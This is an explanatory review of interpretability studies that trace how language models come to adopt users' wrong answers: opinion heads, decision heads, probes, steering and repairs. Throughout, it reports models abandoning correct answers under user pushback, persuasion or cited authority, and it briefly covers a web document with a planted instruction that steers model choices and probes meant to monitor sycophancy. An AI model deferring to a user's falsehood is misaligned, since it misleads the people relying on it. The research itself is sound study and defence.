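When a user says "I believe the answer is (B)", some part of the model has to carry that information to the last token position, where the model chooses a letter. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 searched for such parts among whole layers, attention heads or both. Parts that affect the final answer were fairly easy to find, but it was harder to distinguish those that carry the user's opinion from those that deliver whatever answer the model gives.

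### Heads that favour an apology

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of the five studies, tested how three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B respond when a user objects without offering another answer. (The helium example came from a different group, led by Sixing Chen.) After the model answers, the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Replies that give way tend to start with "Apologies", and replies that stand firm tend to start with "Yes". The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured "Apologies" over "Yes".

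The researchers used path patching to estimate each head's direct effect on this preference, taking the replacement values from a matched prompt in which the user agrees with the model. In Llama-2-13B, the two strongest heads changed the score by 5.1% and 3.8%, and only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the top heads with averages over the agreeing prompts, adding more heads at each step. The first few steps barely changed how often the model apologised, but by the end the apology rate had fallen from almost 100% to 18%, and accuracy after the challenge had risen from about 30% to 44%.

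Wei Chen and colleagues also tried to correct the behavior by training only the top 64 heads, a method they call pinpoint tuning. They used conversations in which the assistant keeps its correct answers and revises its wrong ones. The share of correct answers that Llama-2-13B kept when challenged rose from 18.89% to 86.72%. Training the whole model raised it to 84.06%, but also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 33.89% to 25.32%. With pinpoint tuning, that accuracy rose slightly, to 35.48%.

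This is a good practical result, but it is weak evidence about where sycophancy is located. Training 64 randomly chosen heads produced about four fifths of the same improvement, raising the share of correct answers kept to 74.05% on average. Training can reduce sycophancy by changing heads that played no part in causing it.

The heads may also have more to do with apologising than with changing the answer. Llama-2-13B admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions but switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 81.11%. The training also did not generalise to the opinion-matching test by Perez and colleagues, where the model's agreement with the user fell only from 83.46% to 81.29%.

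### The layers where the answers diverge

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang and colleagues studied users who do name an answer. A sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" led the seven models they tested to choose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 13.6% higher with "I believe" than with "They believe". Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed agreement by no more than 4.4% in any model.

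The researchers used the logit lens to follow the four answer options through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In the early layers, the readings were similar with and without the user's opinion. They diverged at about layers 16 to 19, where the correct answer took the lead without the opinion and the user's answer took the lead with it. When the opinion was present, the correct answer never built up a strong lead that it later lost.

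To test for a cause, Wang and colleagues patched the residual stream between runs with and without the user's opinion. Values from the run without an opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. But they patched at the layer where the two runs' outputs differed most, layer 32, the model's last. A patch there moves the finished answer from one run to the other, so it would have worked whatever had caused the sycophancy.

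The study therefore dates the change in the answer fairly well, but not the arrival of the opinion, which the logit lens can miss.

### Steering heads under pushback

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) returned to the bare objection in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, using Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model dropped a correct answer from those in which it kept one. They used a separate probe for each attention head, each layer's MLP output and each layer's residual stream.

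A linear probe has a weight vector w, which points from "kept the answer" towards "dropped it". The researchers used this vector to steer the model, changing an activation h to

h + s · w / |w|

A negative s pushes the activation away from sycophancy. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user objected.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
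| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, although in Llama a random direction produced a third of the improvement. On other questions, the effect was much smaller in Llama and varied in Gemma. On a sample of exam questions from MMLU, the rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. On school science questions, Gemma's rate hardly changed.

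In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate, yet steering the residual stream did not reduce sycophancy. Sycophancy can therefore be easy to detect in a part of the model that is not a good place to change it.

Genadi and colleagues found that the heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's objection. These heads might carry the user's doubt into the new answer. But they also attended to the model's own apology, so they may partly reflect a reply that had already begun to agree with the user.

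### Separating the opinion from the answer

In the helium example, a head that promotes hydrogen might carry the user's opinion, or it might be a general-purpose head that retrieves the letter of the chosen option. In a September 2026 study, Sixing Chen and colleagues used a label-swap control, which changes the letter without any opinion, to distinguish between these two possibilities.

The researchers studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The main questions came from 15 MMLU subjects in science, medicine and engineering, leaving out subjects such as mathematics that mostly need calculation. This left 2,476 candidate questions. Llama answered some of these correctly through every swap of labels and texts. At least one wrong opinion changed its answer on 32.8% of that group, and only those questions went into the analysis.

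The researchers first patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Each time, they took the values from the ordinary run, in which the model answers helium, and put them into the label-swapped run. The patch had almost no effect through layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17 on. Before layer 17, then, the last position held almost no information about which letter was correct.

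When they put the same values into the run with the opinion, the effect began to rise at around layer 12. So something that later produced the answer "hydrogen" had reached the last position about five layers before the model began to retrieve an answer. The logit lens could not detect it. At layer 16 of the ordinary run, the lens gave the correct letter a probability of 0.23 among the four options, which is about chance.

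Sixing Chen and colleagues call the earlier step opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval. They placed the boundary between them after the last layer where the typical effect of the label-swap patch was below 0.1 (on the scale where 1 is full recovery). Any threshold from 0.050 to 0.131 would have left the boundary unchanged in all three models.

They next patched each head individually at the last position. From layer 17 onwards, largely the same heads mattered with the opinion as with swapped labels (a correlation of 0.85), as one would expect of heads that retrieve any answer. Before layer 17, the correlation was 0.26. Several early heads had a strong effect when there was an opinion and little when there was none. The researchers call these "opinion heads".

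Probes supported this division. A probe on the output of an opinion head could identify the option the user had named, but not the correct one. A probe on the output of a retrieval head could identify whichever answer the model was about to give.

An opinion head might carry the user's wrong answer itself, such as hydrogen, or only a pointer to the option that the user prefers. To test this, the researchers paired unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and moved one head's output from the first question to the second. If the head carried the answer itself, the model should become more likely to give the first question's wrong answer to the second question. Moving a retrieval head's output had this effect, but moving an opinion head's output had only about a fifth as much. Opinion heads therefore seem to carry mostly a pointer, which makes sense only in the prompt it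 came from.

The order of the layers and the effects of the patches both fit the invented example in which an early head redirects a late one. But the researchers did not use path patching to test the connection between the two groups, so they haven't shown which retrieval heads read the pointer or whether it changes their queries.

### Removing the opinion heads

Before patching, Llama gave sycophantic answers to all of the selected questions. Patching the four strongest opinion heads together reduced the share to 13.5%, and patching more heads made little further difference.

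The researchers also removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. Patching changes only what differs between the two runs, while zeroing removes everything else the head contributes as well, so zeroing is a better test of whether switching a head off would be safe. The table compares the models, and its last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a single head is zeroed.

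| Model | First layer of answer retrieval | Answers still sycophantic after patching | Largest gain with the opinion | Largest loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 | 5.3 |

The opinion is much less concentrated in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama. Matching the effect of four heads in Llama took twenty in Gemma, and no single head in Mistral or Gemma had more than about 40% of the effect of Llama's strongest. A repair that targets a few heads may therefore work well in one model and poorly in another of similar size.

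To see whether assistant training creates these heads, the researchers repeated the analysis on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)" in both the base and assistant-trained models, because "I" and "you" don't refer to fixed speakers in a base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both models, as were nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads.

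Training made the early heads stronger. The ten with the largest effects in the trained model averaged 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Picking the heads that are strongest after training tends to exaggerate the increase, but the same procedure showed no increase for the retrieval heads. Training therefore seems to have amplified an existing way of using answers stated in the prompt. This fits Yao and colleagues' results, which suggest that some sycophantic agreement is ordinary reliance on the text.

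### Other wordings, and a user who names no answer

If the heads carry an opinion and not just the letter B, they should also matter when the user words that opinion differently. Sixing Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching in Llama with four new formats and compared the ten strongest early heads in each with the original ten.

| Format | What the user says | Heads shared with the original ten | Correlation across early heads |
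|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia | Names a wrong answer to a question with no options or letters | 8 | 0.85 |
| Two turns | Rejects the model's correct answer and proposes another | 8 | 0.73 |
| Description | Describes the wrong option without using its words | 8 | 0.86 |
| Content-free pushback | Asks "Are you sure?" and proposes nothing | 4 | 0.27 |

In the third format, for instance, the user believes the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The sentence includes neither "hydrogen" nor the letter B, so a head could not succeed by copying a word from it. The researchers also checked whether the ten opinion heads were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, but none passed the standard tests.

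The result for pushback is harder to interpret. Four shared heads out of ten is much less than eight, but far more than chance. Layers 0 to 16 contain 544 heads, so two random sets of ten would share 0.2 heads on average. Pushback seems to use some of the opinion heads, along with others that don't matter when the user names an answer.

Some of these other heads had the opposite effect when the user named an answer, working slightly against the sycophantic choice. After pushback, probes could read the model's original correct answer from several of them. The researchers conclude that these heads suppress that answer. This is plausible, since the user has offered no answer to copy, but a probe shows only that a head's output identifies the answer, not that it lowers its logit.

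Mistral gave similar results. Gemma rarely changed its answer after pushback, which left only 12 usable questions, too few to test. The two earlier studies, by Wei Chen and colleagues and by Genadi and colleagues, used bare objections, so the heads they found may not be the ones that carry a stated opinion.

### How persuasion redirects attention

Sun and colleagues (May 2026) traced the effect of a persuasive passage through the model in more detail. In their prompts, the user argues for a wrong answer before listing the options, and ends with "I'm sure you'll agree that this is the answer." A separate instruction tells the model to prioritize factual accuracy over agreeing with the user. The researchers worked backwards from the answer in Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B.

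They first replaced each head's output with its value from a run without the argument. In every model, one or two heads in the middle layers stood out. In Llama, patching head 24 in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points on average, compared with 12.00 for the next best head. Layer 17 is also where answer retrieval starts in the slightly newer Llama that Sixing Chen and colleagues studied.

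This "decision head" appears to copy an option without working out which one is right. Its outputs form four clusters, one for each option, arranged like the corners of a triangular pyramid. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from the correct option's corner to the wrong option's corner. Patching only the three dimensions that contain the pyramid restored 50.41 points, while patching all the others restored nothing.

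Restoring only the head's attention pattern recovered 42.10 points, or 89% of what restoring its full output recovered, so persuasion works mainly by changing which option the head attends to.

Sun and colleagues then looked for one direction on the query side and one on the key side that would together reproduce the head's attention scores as closely as possible. If r is the residual stream at the last position and rⱼ the one at option j, the score becomes approximately

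(q · r) × c × (k · rⱼ)

where q and k are the two directions and c is a constant. The first two factors are the same for every option, and their product is positive. The option with the largest k · rⱼ therefore receives the most attention. The researchers call this number the option-routing feature.

The researchers tested the feature by removing it from all the keys and then adding it back for one chosen option, at eight times its usual standard deviation. Llama then selected that option 55.71% of the time and Qwen 89.52%, compared with 25% by chance. Random directions had no effect. The test shows that the feature can control the answer, but because eight standard deviations is a very large change, it doesn't show that the feature's normal variation explains every persuaded answer.

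The last step was to find what changes the feature, by comparing each passage with its anonymised version, which lacks the name of the wrong answer. The researchers picked out eight earlier heads that attended to the passage and affected the answer. Parts of the name received about six times as much of these heads' attention as other words and punctuation would lead one to expect from its length. The researchers patched all eight heads together at the option tokens, in both directions:

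| Model | Decision head, full output | Decision head, attention only | Eight early heads, name removed | Eight early heads, name added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47.28 points | 42.10 points | 46% | 72% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 65.72 points | 56.87 points | 63% | 12% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 36.42 points | 27.05 points | 55% | 66% |
| Qwen3 4B (stronger of two heads) | 36.10 points | 28.16 points | 26% | 32% |

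The last two columns show how much of the difference between the two versions the patch reproduced. The early part of the pathway is less complete than the late part. In Gemma, the eight heads seem to be needed for much of the effect but can produce little of it alone, which is the pattern of an AND gate. In Qwen, most of the effect must travel through other heads.

Unlike in the study of opinion heads, the researchers here also tested whether the early layers affect the answer through the decision heads' attention. When they patched the early layers but held that attention fixed, much of the change in the answer disappeared. Copying only the changed attention into an otherwise untouched run reproduced much of the change.

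The signal appears at different positions in the two studies. The opinion heads write to the last position, where they could alter a late head's query, whereas the persuasive passage changes the option tokens and so alters the keys. The order of the prompt may explain this difference. Sun and colleagues put the argument before the options, so the option tokens can draw on it. In the two-turn conversations of Sixing Chen and colleagues, the user's opinion comes after the options. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the opinion cannot change the option tokens and must reach the last position by another route.

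### A repair, and what else the heads do

Sun and colleagues used their account to design a small repair. They left the model's weights alone and added a correction to the keys that the decision heads read. For a token with vector h, the key changes from Wh to

Wh + B(Aᵀh)

W is the head's existing key matrix. Aᵀ extracts two numbers from h, and B turns them into an adjustment to the key. Training adjusted A and B to make the heads attend more to the correct option and less to the one the user argued for, while leaving answers to ordinary prompts unchanged.

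On new questions, accuracy under persuasion rose from 53.70% to 75.13% in Llama and from 48.81% to 90.08% in OLMo. Gemma gained the least, 12.30 points. The repaired models kept 95–96% of their decisions on prompts without an argument. Training the same correction on random heads in the same layer made almost no difference, whereas in pinpoint tuning random heads did nearly as well as the selected ones. Reversing the correction made all four models easier to persuade.

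The repair also worked on a type of argument left out of its training. The passages appealed to logic, credibility or emotion, and corrections trained on two of these types raised accuracy on the third by 8.5 to 45.2 percentage points. The test sets were small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama's accuracy after the repair runs from 65% to 85%.

The repair had more mixed results in a second task, in which the model chooses the best of four web documents and one of them contains an instruction to choose it. Llama picked that document 83.66% of the time before the repair and 36.60% after. But when no document contained such an instruction, the repaired models kept only 68–82% of their original choices.

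The decision heads also respond to good evidence, so repairing them calls for caution. Sun and colleagues tested them on questions that can't be answered until a further sentence supplies the missing fact. In Llama and Gemma, a decision head had the largest effect of any head, and patching it alone produced the newly justified answer in 44.6% and 47.4% of cases, respectively. If the decision heads ignored the context, the model would resist good evidence as well as bad arguments. The repair is more selective than that, but keeping old answers on ordinary prompts does not show that the model can still change its answer when given good evidence.

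### How complete are the two accounts?

The checklist for a claimed circuit asks for more than a list of heads that matter. The two most detailed studies meet different parts of it:

| Test | Sixing Chen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts identified | Opinion heads and retrieval heads at the last position | Early heads, a feature of the option tokens, and decision heads |
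| Connections tested | None | From early layers to the decision heads' attention |
| Proposed circuit run alone | No | No |
| Effect of removing a group | Four heads account for most of the sycophancy in Llama | Eight early heads account for 26–63% of the effect of the name |
| Comparison with random heads | None for the ablations | Yes, for the repair |
| Separate test questions | None for the ablations, though the heads recur in new formats | Yes, for steering the feature and for the repair |
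| More than one replacement value | Values from the run without an opinion, and zero | Values from a neutral prompt and from an anonymised passage |

Neither study switches off the rest of the model to see whether the proposed parts can produce the behaviour, so neither has a score for faithfulness. The opinion heads come close to passing the simpler, removal-based test of completeness in Llama, where removing the opinion signal from four heads nearly eliminates the sycophantic answers. But Sixing Chen and colleagues used only denoising. Patching the four heads in the opposite direction would show whether their outputs alone can change the model's answer from helium to hydrogen. This experiment would take little compute, but it would not replace a test of the whole circuit, because the retrieval heads and everything else would still be running.

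Both studies also search for heads only on questions where the model gave in to the user. In Llama, these were about a third of the questions that passed the earlier screens in one study, and 277 of 1,179 question-argument combinations in the other. Sixing Chen and colleagues also use the most effective wrong opinion. Both choices give a clear signal to trace, but they probably make the heads look more powerful than they are on a typical question.

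The selection also leaves out the cases in which the model kept the correct answer. The opinion heads might be just as active there, with the correct answer too far ahead for the opinion to overturn. Alternatively, the opinion might never reach the last position, or other heads might counteract it. Each possibility would need a different repair, and a monitor that tracked the opinion heads would raise false alarms in the first case but not in the second. Sun and colleagues do include arguments that failed to persuade the model, both when they test their repair and when they plot the decision heads' outputs. For these arguments the outputs stay at the correct corner, so the argument evidently did not redirect the head, but the plots do not show whether the early heads had passed on the name.

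## Does the model register the error while it agrees?

Opinion heads bring the user's wrong answer to the last token position, but finding them does not show what happens to the right one. Suppose a model that can identify helium agrees with the user that the answer is hydrogen. The model may never detect the error, which would leave a monitor no error signal to read. It may detect the error but have other parts override that signal, which a monitor could still read. Or it may lose the correct answer between the question and the reply, in which case a monitor would have to look for that answer before it was lost.

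Models sometimes agree with a false claim because they don't know it is false. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore checks both whether each answer was correct without pressure and whether the model abandoned it under pressure. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that models give in more often when their own answer was wrong to begin with. To exclude such cases, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) keeps only facts that a small model judges correctly.

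A model can defend some of its correct answers better than others. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions it had answered correctly and confidently. When one user insistently disagreed, the model changed its answer on 65.5% of questions that needed calculation, but on only 34% of biology questions. They suggest that the model can check a user's claim more easily against a stored fact than against an answer it has to work out.

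### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey argues that the model detects the error and agrees anyway. The study covers twelve open-weight models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one task, the user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, which uses different facts, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls this task "factual lying", although the model only has to respond differently to true and false statements.

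For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their average output at the last prompt token differed between right and wrong claims, regardless of which answer the difference favoured. Pandey then listed the top √N heads for each task, where N is the number of heads in the model. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list has 15. The two lists shared 13 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the median overlap was 67%, with a range from 40% to 87%.

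Patching individual heads gave less consistent results. The two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the ranking by size had put 21 of 32 heads on both tasks' lists.

Pandey also used path patching to measure the effects of connections, or edges. Across 275 edges in Gemma-2-2B, the effects in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.993. Adding a third task, in which the prompt tells the model to lie, gave correlations of 0.973 to 0.996 across 216 edges. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the correlations were 0.988 to 0.995. These results are much stronger than an overlap between lists, although a few very strong edges can dominate a correlation.

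Pandey set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. Agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge.

However, the comparison of right and wrong opinions mixes cases in which the model agreed with cases in which it disagreed. Gemma normally rejected 72% of the wrong opinions, so the average difference mostly reflects prompts on which it was about to say no. The shared heads might help to produce that answer. When Pandey converted the heads' common direction into tokens, one end favoured words such as "neither" and "none", and the other favoured "yep" and "agreed".

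Gemma may also have lacked many of the facts. If it answers at random when it lacks a fact, 69% accuracy on true-or-false statements means that it has only about 38% of the answers (0.38 + 0.62/2 = 0.69). Missing knowledge could then explain much of its 28% agreement, and Pandey reports no screening for this.

Qwen3-8B provides better evidence that a model can register an error while agreeing, because it agreed with every wrong opinion in its test. Pandey trained a probe on this model to tell wrong opinions from right ones, then used it to separate false isolated statements from true ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.85, meaning that it ranked a random false statement and a random true one correctly 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Something related to falsehood was therefore present before the model agreed, though a probe cannot show whether the model used it.

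### Do these heads produce agreement or resist it?

Switching off Pandey's shared heads in Gemma-2-2B nearly tripled agreement, which should have fallen if those heads produced sycophancy. Most of the evidence suggests that they push against the user's answer. The opinion heads seem to push the model towards it, since zeroing them reduces agreement.

The table shows how much the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing changed when Pandey zeroed the shared heads. Positive values mean more agreement. The control heads' outputs are similar in size to those of the shared heads.

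| Model | Shared heads zeroed | Change from shared heads | Change from control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

Qwen3-8B is the exception, because zeroing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. The same selection method can therefore find heads with opposite effects in different models. Qwen3-8B's factual accuracy was 50% both before and after the intervention, and Pandey counts this as preserved accuracy. But the statements come in true and false versions, so a model that always gave the same answer would also score 50%, and the unchanged score cannot show that the intervention left the model's knowledge intact. The results for Gemma and for Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracy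 went from 68.5% to 67.5%, are more informative.

Sixing Chen and colleagues object that Pandey's comparison finds heads that track truthfulness, not the opinion. This could explain why the two groups found heads with opposite effects. The objection weakens the claim that Pandey's heads cause agreement, but it supports the claim that the model registers the error.

Even so, Gemma judged isolated statements just as well with all 13 heads switched off, so other parts of the model must be able to distinguish true from false, at least when these heads are missing. Gemma's top shared heads also attended to much the same tokens whether the user was right or wrong. Apparently, those tokens already carried the information that the claim was false, and the heads passed it on.

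One experiment seems to support the opposite view. Pandey ablated all the attention heads and then restored the top shared ones. Restoring two heads returned Gemma-2-2B to its normal rate of agreement, and restoring one raised Phi-4's rate to 41%. But the intact Phi-4 agreed only 1% of the time, so the restored head does not reproduce the model's normal behaviour. With almost every head ablated, very little information about the question reaches the last position, so a small change there may decide between yes and no.

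The case is also weaker in the largest models. Replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages changed agreement by 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Pandey attributes this to backups in large models, which is plausible because the 57 heads are about 1% of the total. But nobody has identified those backups or removed them together with the shared heads.

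Pandey still describes the heads as causally sufficient at this size. Restoring their clean values recovered about 13% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, while restoring random heads recovered almost none. The heads therefore have an effect, but most of the difference must come from elsewhere.

Stronger evidence comes from removing, throughout the residual stream, the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones. This raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. The direction therefore matters for disagreement at 70 billion parameters, even if no small set of heads is necessary.

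### Is the correct answer erased?

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue for the third possibility. They gave three models four-choice medical questions, each followed by a hint that someone believed a particular wrong answer was correct. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had much less effect.

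Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise barely mattered, which seems to conflict with this result. But their users described their own level of skill, often in an unrelated subject, while these hints cited a recognised medical role.

Joswin and colleagues trained probes to read the correct letter from the last token position, using runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with the physician's hint. On questions where the hint had changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers. Non-linear probes failed as well. Where the model had resisted the hint, the probes still worked. They conclude that the physician's authority erases the correct answer.

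The probe's 5% accuracy suggests that it is decoding some other answer, presumably the physician's. If the correct answer were simply missing, the probe would still be right about 25% of the time by chance.

On these questions, the model gives the correct letter when there is no hint, so a probe trained on runs without hints cannot learn to distinguish the correct answer from the answer the model is about to give. These differ once a hint changes the model's answer. A probe that predicts the model's upcoming answer would therefore miss the correct letter when the hint changed the answer and find it when the answer stayed the same, regardless of whether the model still represented the correct answer. A non-linear probe would have the same problem.

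The layers fit this explanation too. The physician's answer overtakes the correct one at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma, the same layers where Sixing Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins in these models. The probes fail when the model starts to write its answer at the last position.

The hint comes after the question and the options, so the model processes those identically with and without it. Anything the model computed at those positions about the correct answer remains available for later heads to copy.

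One of the researchers' examples shows a model retaining the correct knowledge while agreeing with the hint. Gemma correctly reasons that a patient with untreated diabetes will have low bicarbonate, both with and without the hint. With the hint, it then chooses an option that lists high bicarbonate. In another example, the reasoning changes. Without a hint, Qwen3-8B correctly links a baby's caramel-scented nappies to maple syrup urine disease. It links them to a different disease when the physician's answer requires it.

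Kumarappan and Mujoo found a similar pattern when several AI models argued for a wrong answer. With these arguments in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 75.75% of the 400 questions, and probes trained on the questions alone were right only 18.75% of the time at the last layer. When the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier turns, the probes' accuracy fell to 1.5%. Patching the residual stream from the clean run had no effect at layers 10 to 12, began to work at layer 14, and restored almost the whole difference by layer 18. Nearly all of the measurable effect within these layers came from attention.

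They also used autoencoder features at layer 19 to test what the pressure had changed. Setting the 100 most affected features to their average values on clean prompts lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points. Most of this drop came from resetting features that the pressure had weakened, and little came from resetting those it had strengthened. They conclude that pressure suppresses ordinary reasoning rather than activating a separate sycophancy circuit.

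The intervention raised the probability of the correct answer by only 3.5 points, but we can infer little from this about whether the correct answer survived elsewhere in the model. The intervention used an average over many questions, which cannot contain the right letter for a particular question. It also came after layer 18, when the wrong answer was already in place.

### What the probes are asked to detect

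Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, challenge Pandey in a different way. They trained probes on true and false statements of several kinds, including definitions, facts and logical inferences. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on replies in which the model had switched to the user's answer. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic replies, did well on all of them.

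Pandey replies that the two studies used different kinds of probe, and argues that ordinary probes pick up details of their training task, whereas the difference between two averages keeps only what the tasks share. However, Pandey's appendix describes the successful probes as logistic regressions on the full residual stream. Ying and colleagues also used logistic regression, so the kind of probe probably does not explain why the studies' results differ.

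The studies differ more in what their probes had to detect, and where:

| Study | Position and layer | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | Last prompt token, 85% of the way through the layers | Right and wrong user opinions | Is this statement false? | AUROC 0.61 to 0.85 |
| Ying and colleagues | Average over the model's reply, layer 33 of 80 | True and false statements | Did the model switch to the user's answer? | AUROC about 0.55 |
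| Joswin and colleagues | Last prompt token, late layers | Questions without a hint | Which letter is correct, despite the hint? | About 5% right |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Last prompt token, last layer | Questions without arguments | Which letter is correct, despite the arguments? | 1.5% to 18.75% right |

Pandey's probes concern the user's claim before the model replies, while those of Ying and colleagues concern the model's own answer as it gives it. A model could represent the user's claim as false without representing its own reply as a lie. It could also represent "hydrogen" as wrong without having retrieved "helium". The four results are therefore mostly compatible.

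The layer also matters. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey's probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 at layer 22 but only about 0.67 at layer 14. The models may also differ. Ying and colleagues studied Llama and Qwen models, and in Pandey's data for Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for wrong opinions and false statements were only slightly more similar than they would be with shuffled labels.

Moving a classifier to a different token position can by itself produce a false result. Kumarappan and Mujoo fitted a classifier just after the words "The correct answer is (" and then applied it at the start of the model's reply. There, it seemed to show the model giving way on 43.5–48.5% of questions under all 16 conditions, whereas the rates at the original position had ranged from about 10% to almost 100%. When they fitted a new classifier at the start of the reply, large differences between conditions reappeared.

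A better test of erasure would train new probes on runs in which the model agrees with the user and look for the correct answer at several positions. Even if a probe found the correct answer, that would not show that the model uses this information. When Ying and colleagues added their general truth direction to Llama-3.1-8B, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers. Directions for particular kinds of truth mostly improved this preference, but only a little.

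*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) argues less directly for the second possibility. In four reasoning models, the steps that led to sycophantic answers were easier to identify from activations than those that led to correct ones. The paper suggests that suppressing a known answer leaves a trace in the activations. If so, the trace should be stronger when the model was more confident of the right answer, but this remains a hypothesis.

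### Does training create the mechanism or hide it?

Pandey found that the two tasks share 7 of their top 15 heads in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, about ten times as many as expected by chance. Heads that respond to false claims therefore exist before assistant training. Opinion heads also exist before it, although training strengthens them.

Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and assistant-trained models from four families. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer when other models argued for a wrong one. Each model faced only questions it answered confidently on its own, so the pairs are not perfectly matched.

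| Family | Arguments in the user's message: base → trained | Arguments in the assistant's turns: base → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% → 75.8% | 100.0% → 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2% → 87.2% | 96.3% → 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% → 15.2% | 56.9% → 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.8% → 8.3% | 92.1% → 43.2% |

On matched questions, and with a third type of prompt included, the base model agreed with the wrong answer at least as often as the assistant-trained model in 10 of 12 comparisons. The wrong answer also overtook the correct one at nearly the same layer before and after training. These results are good evidence that assistant training did not create the vulnerability, but weaker evidence that base models are sycophantic. Base models are trained to predict text, and "A" is a likely continuation of "all three models agree the answer is A".

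The result also may not extend to other kinds of pressure. In Yao and colleagues' tests, trained models backed down more often than base models after a bare objection. Training could reduce a model's reliance on stated answers and still make it more likely to back down when a user expresses doubt.

Post-training can also change internal representations. Ying and colleagues trained probes on true and false statements and used them to detect sycophantic replies in two Llama models. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions, but only 0.62 in the trained 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in the trained 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that trained models may be more sycophantic because they represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods. But Kumarappan and Mujoo's base models gave in to users at least as often as their trained ones, so a change in representation need not mean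 a change in behaviour.

Pandey argues that later training can hide the mechanism without removing it. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share base weights but had different assistant training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. The number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72, and removing the direction for wrong opinions had a larger effect in the newer model.

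If these heads help the model to object, a simpler explanation is that training may have taught the newer model to rely more on its error signal, so that losing the signal does more harm. The model would then be using the signal better, and no hidden mechanism for agreement would need to survive.

Another pair of models shows that the head rankings reveal little about behaviour. Zephyr-7B, made by further preference training of Mistral-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B. Yet the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks was almost identical in both models, at 0.846 and 0.848. Similarly, the shared heads in Llama mostly persisted when sycophancy fell.

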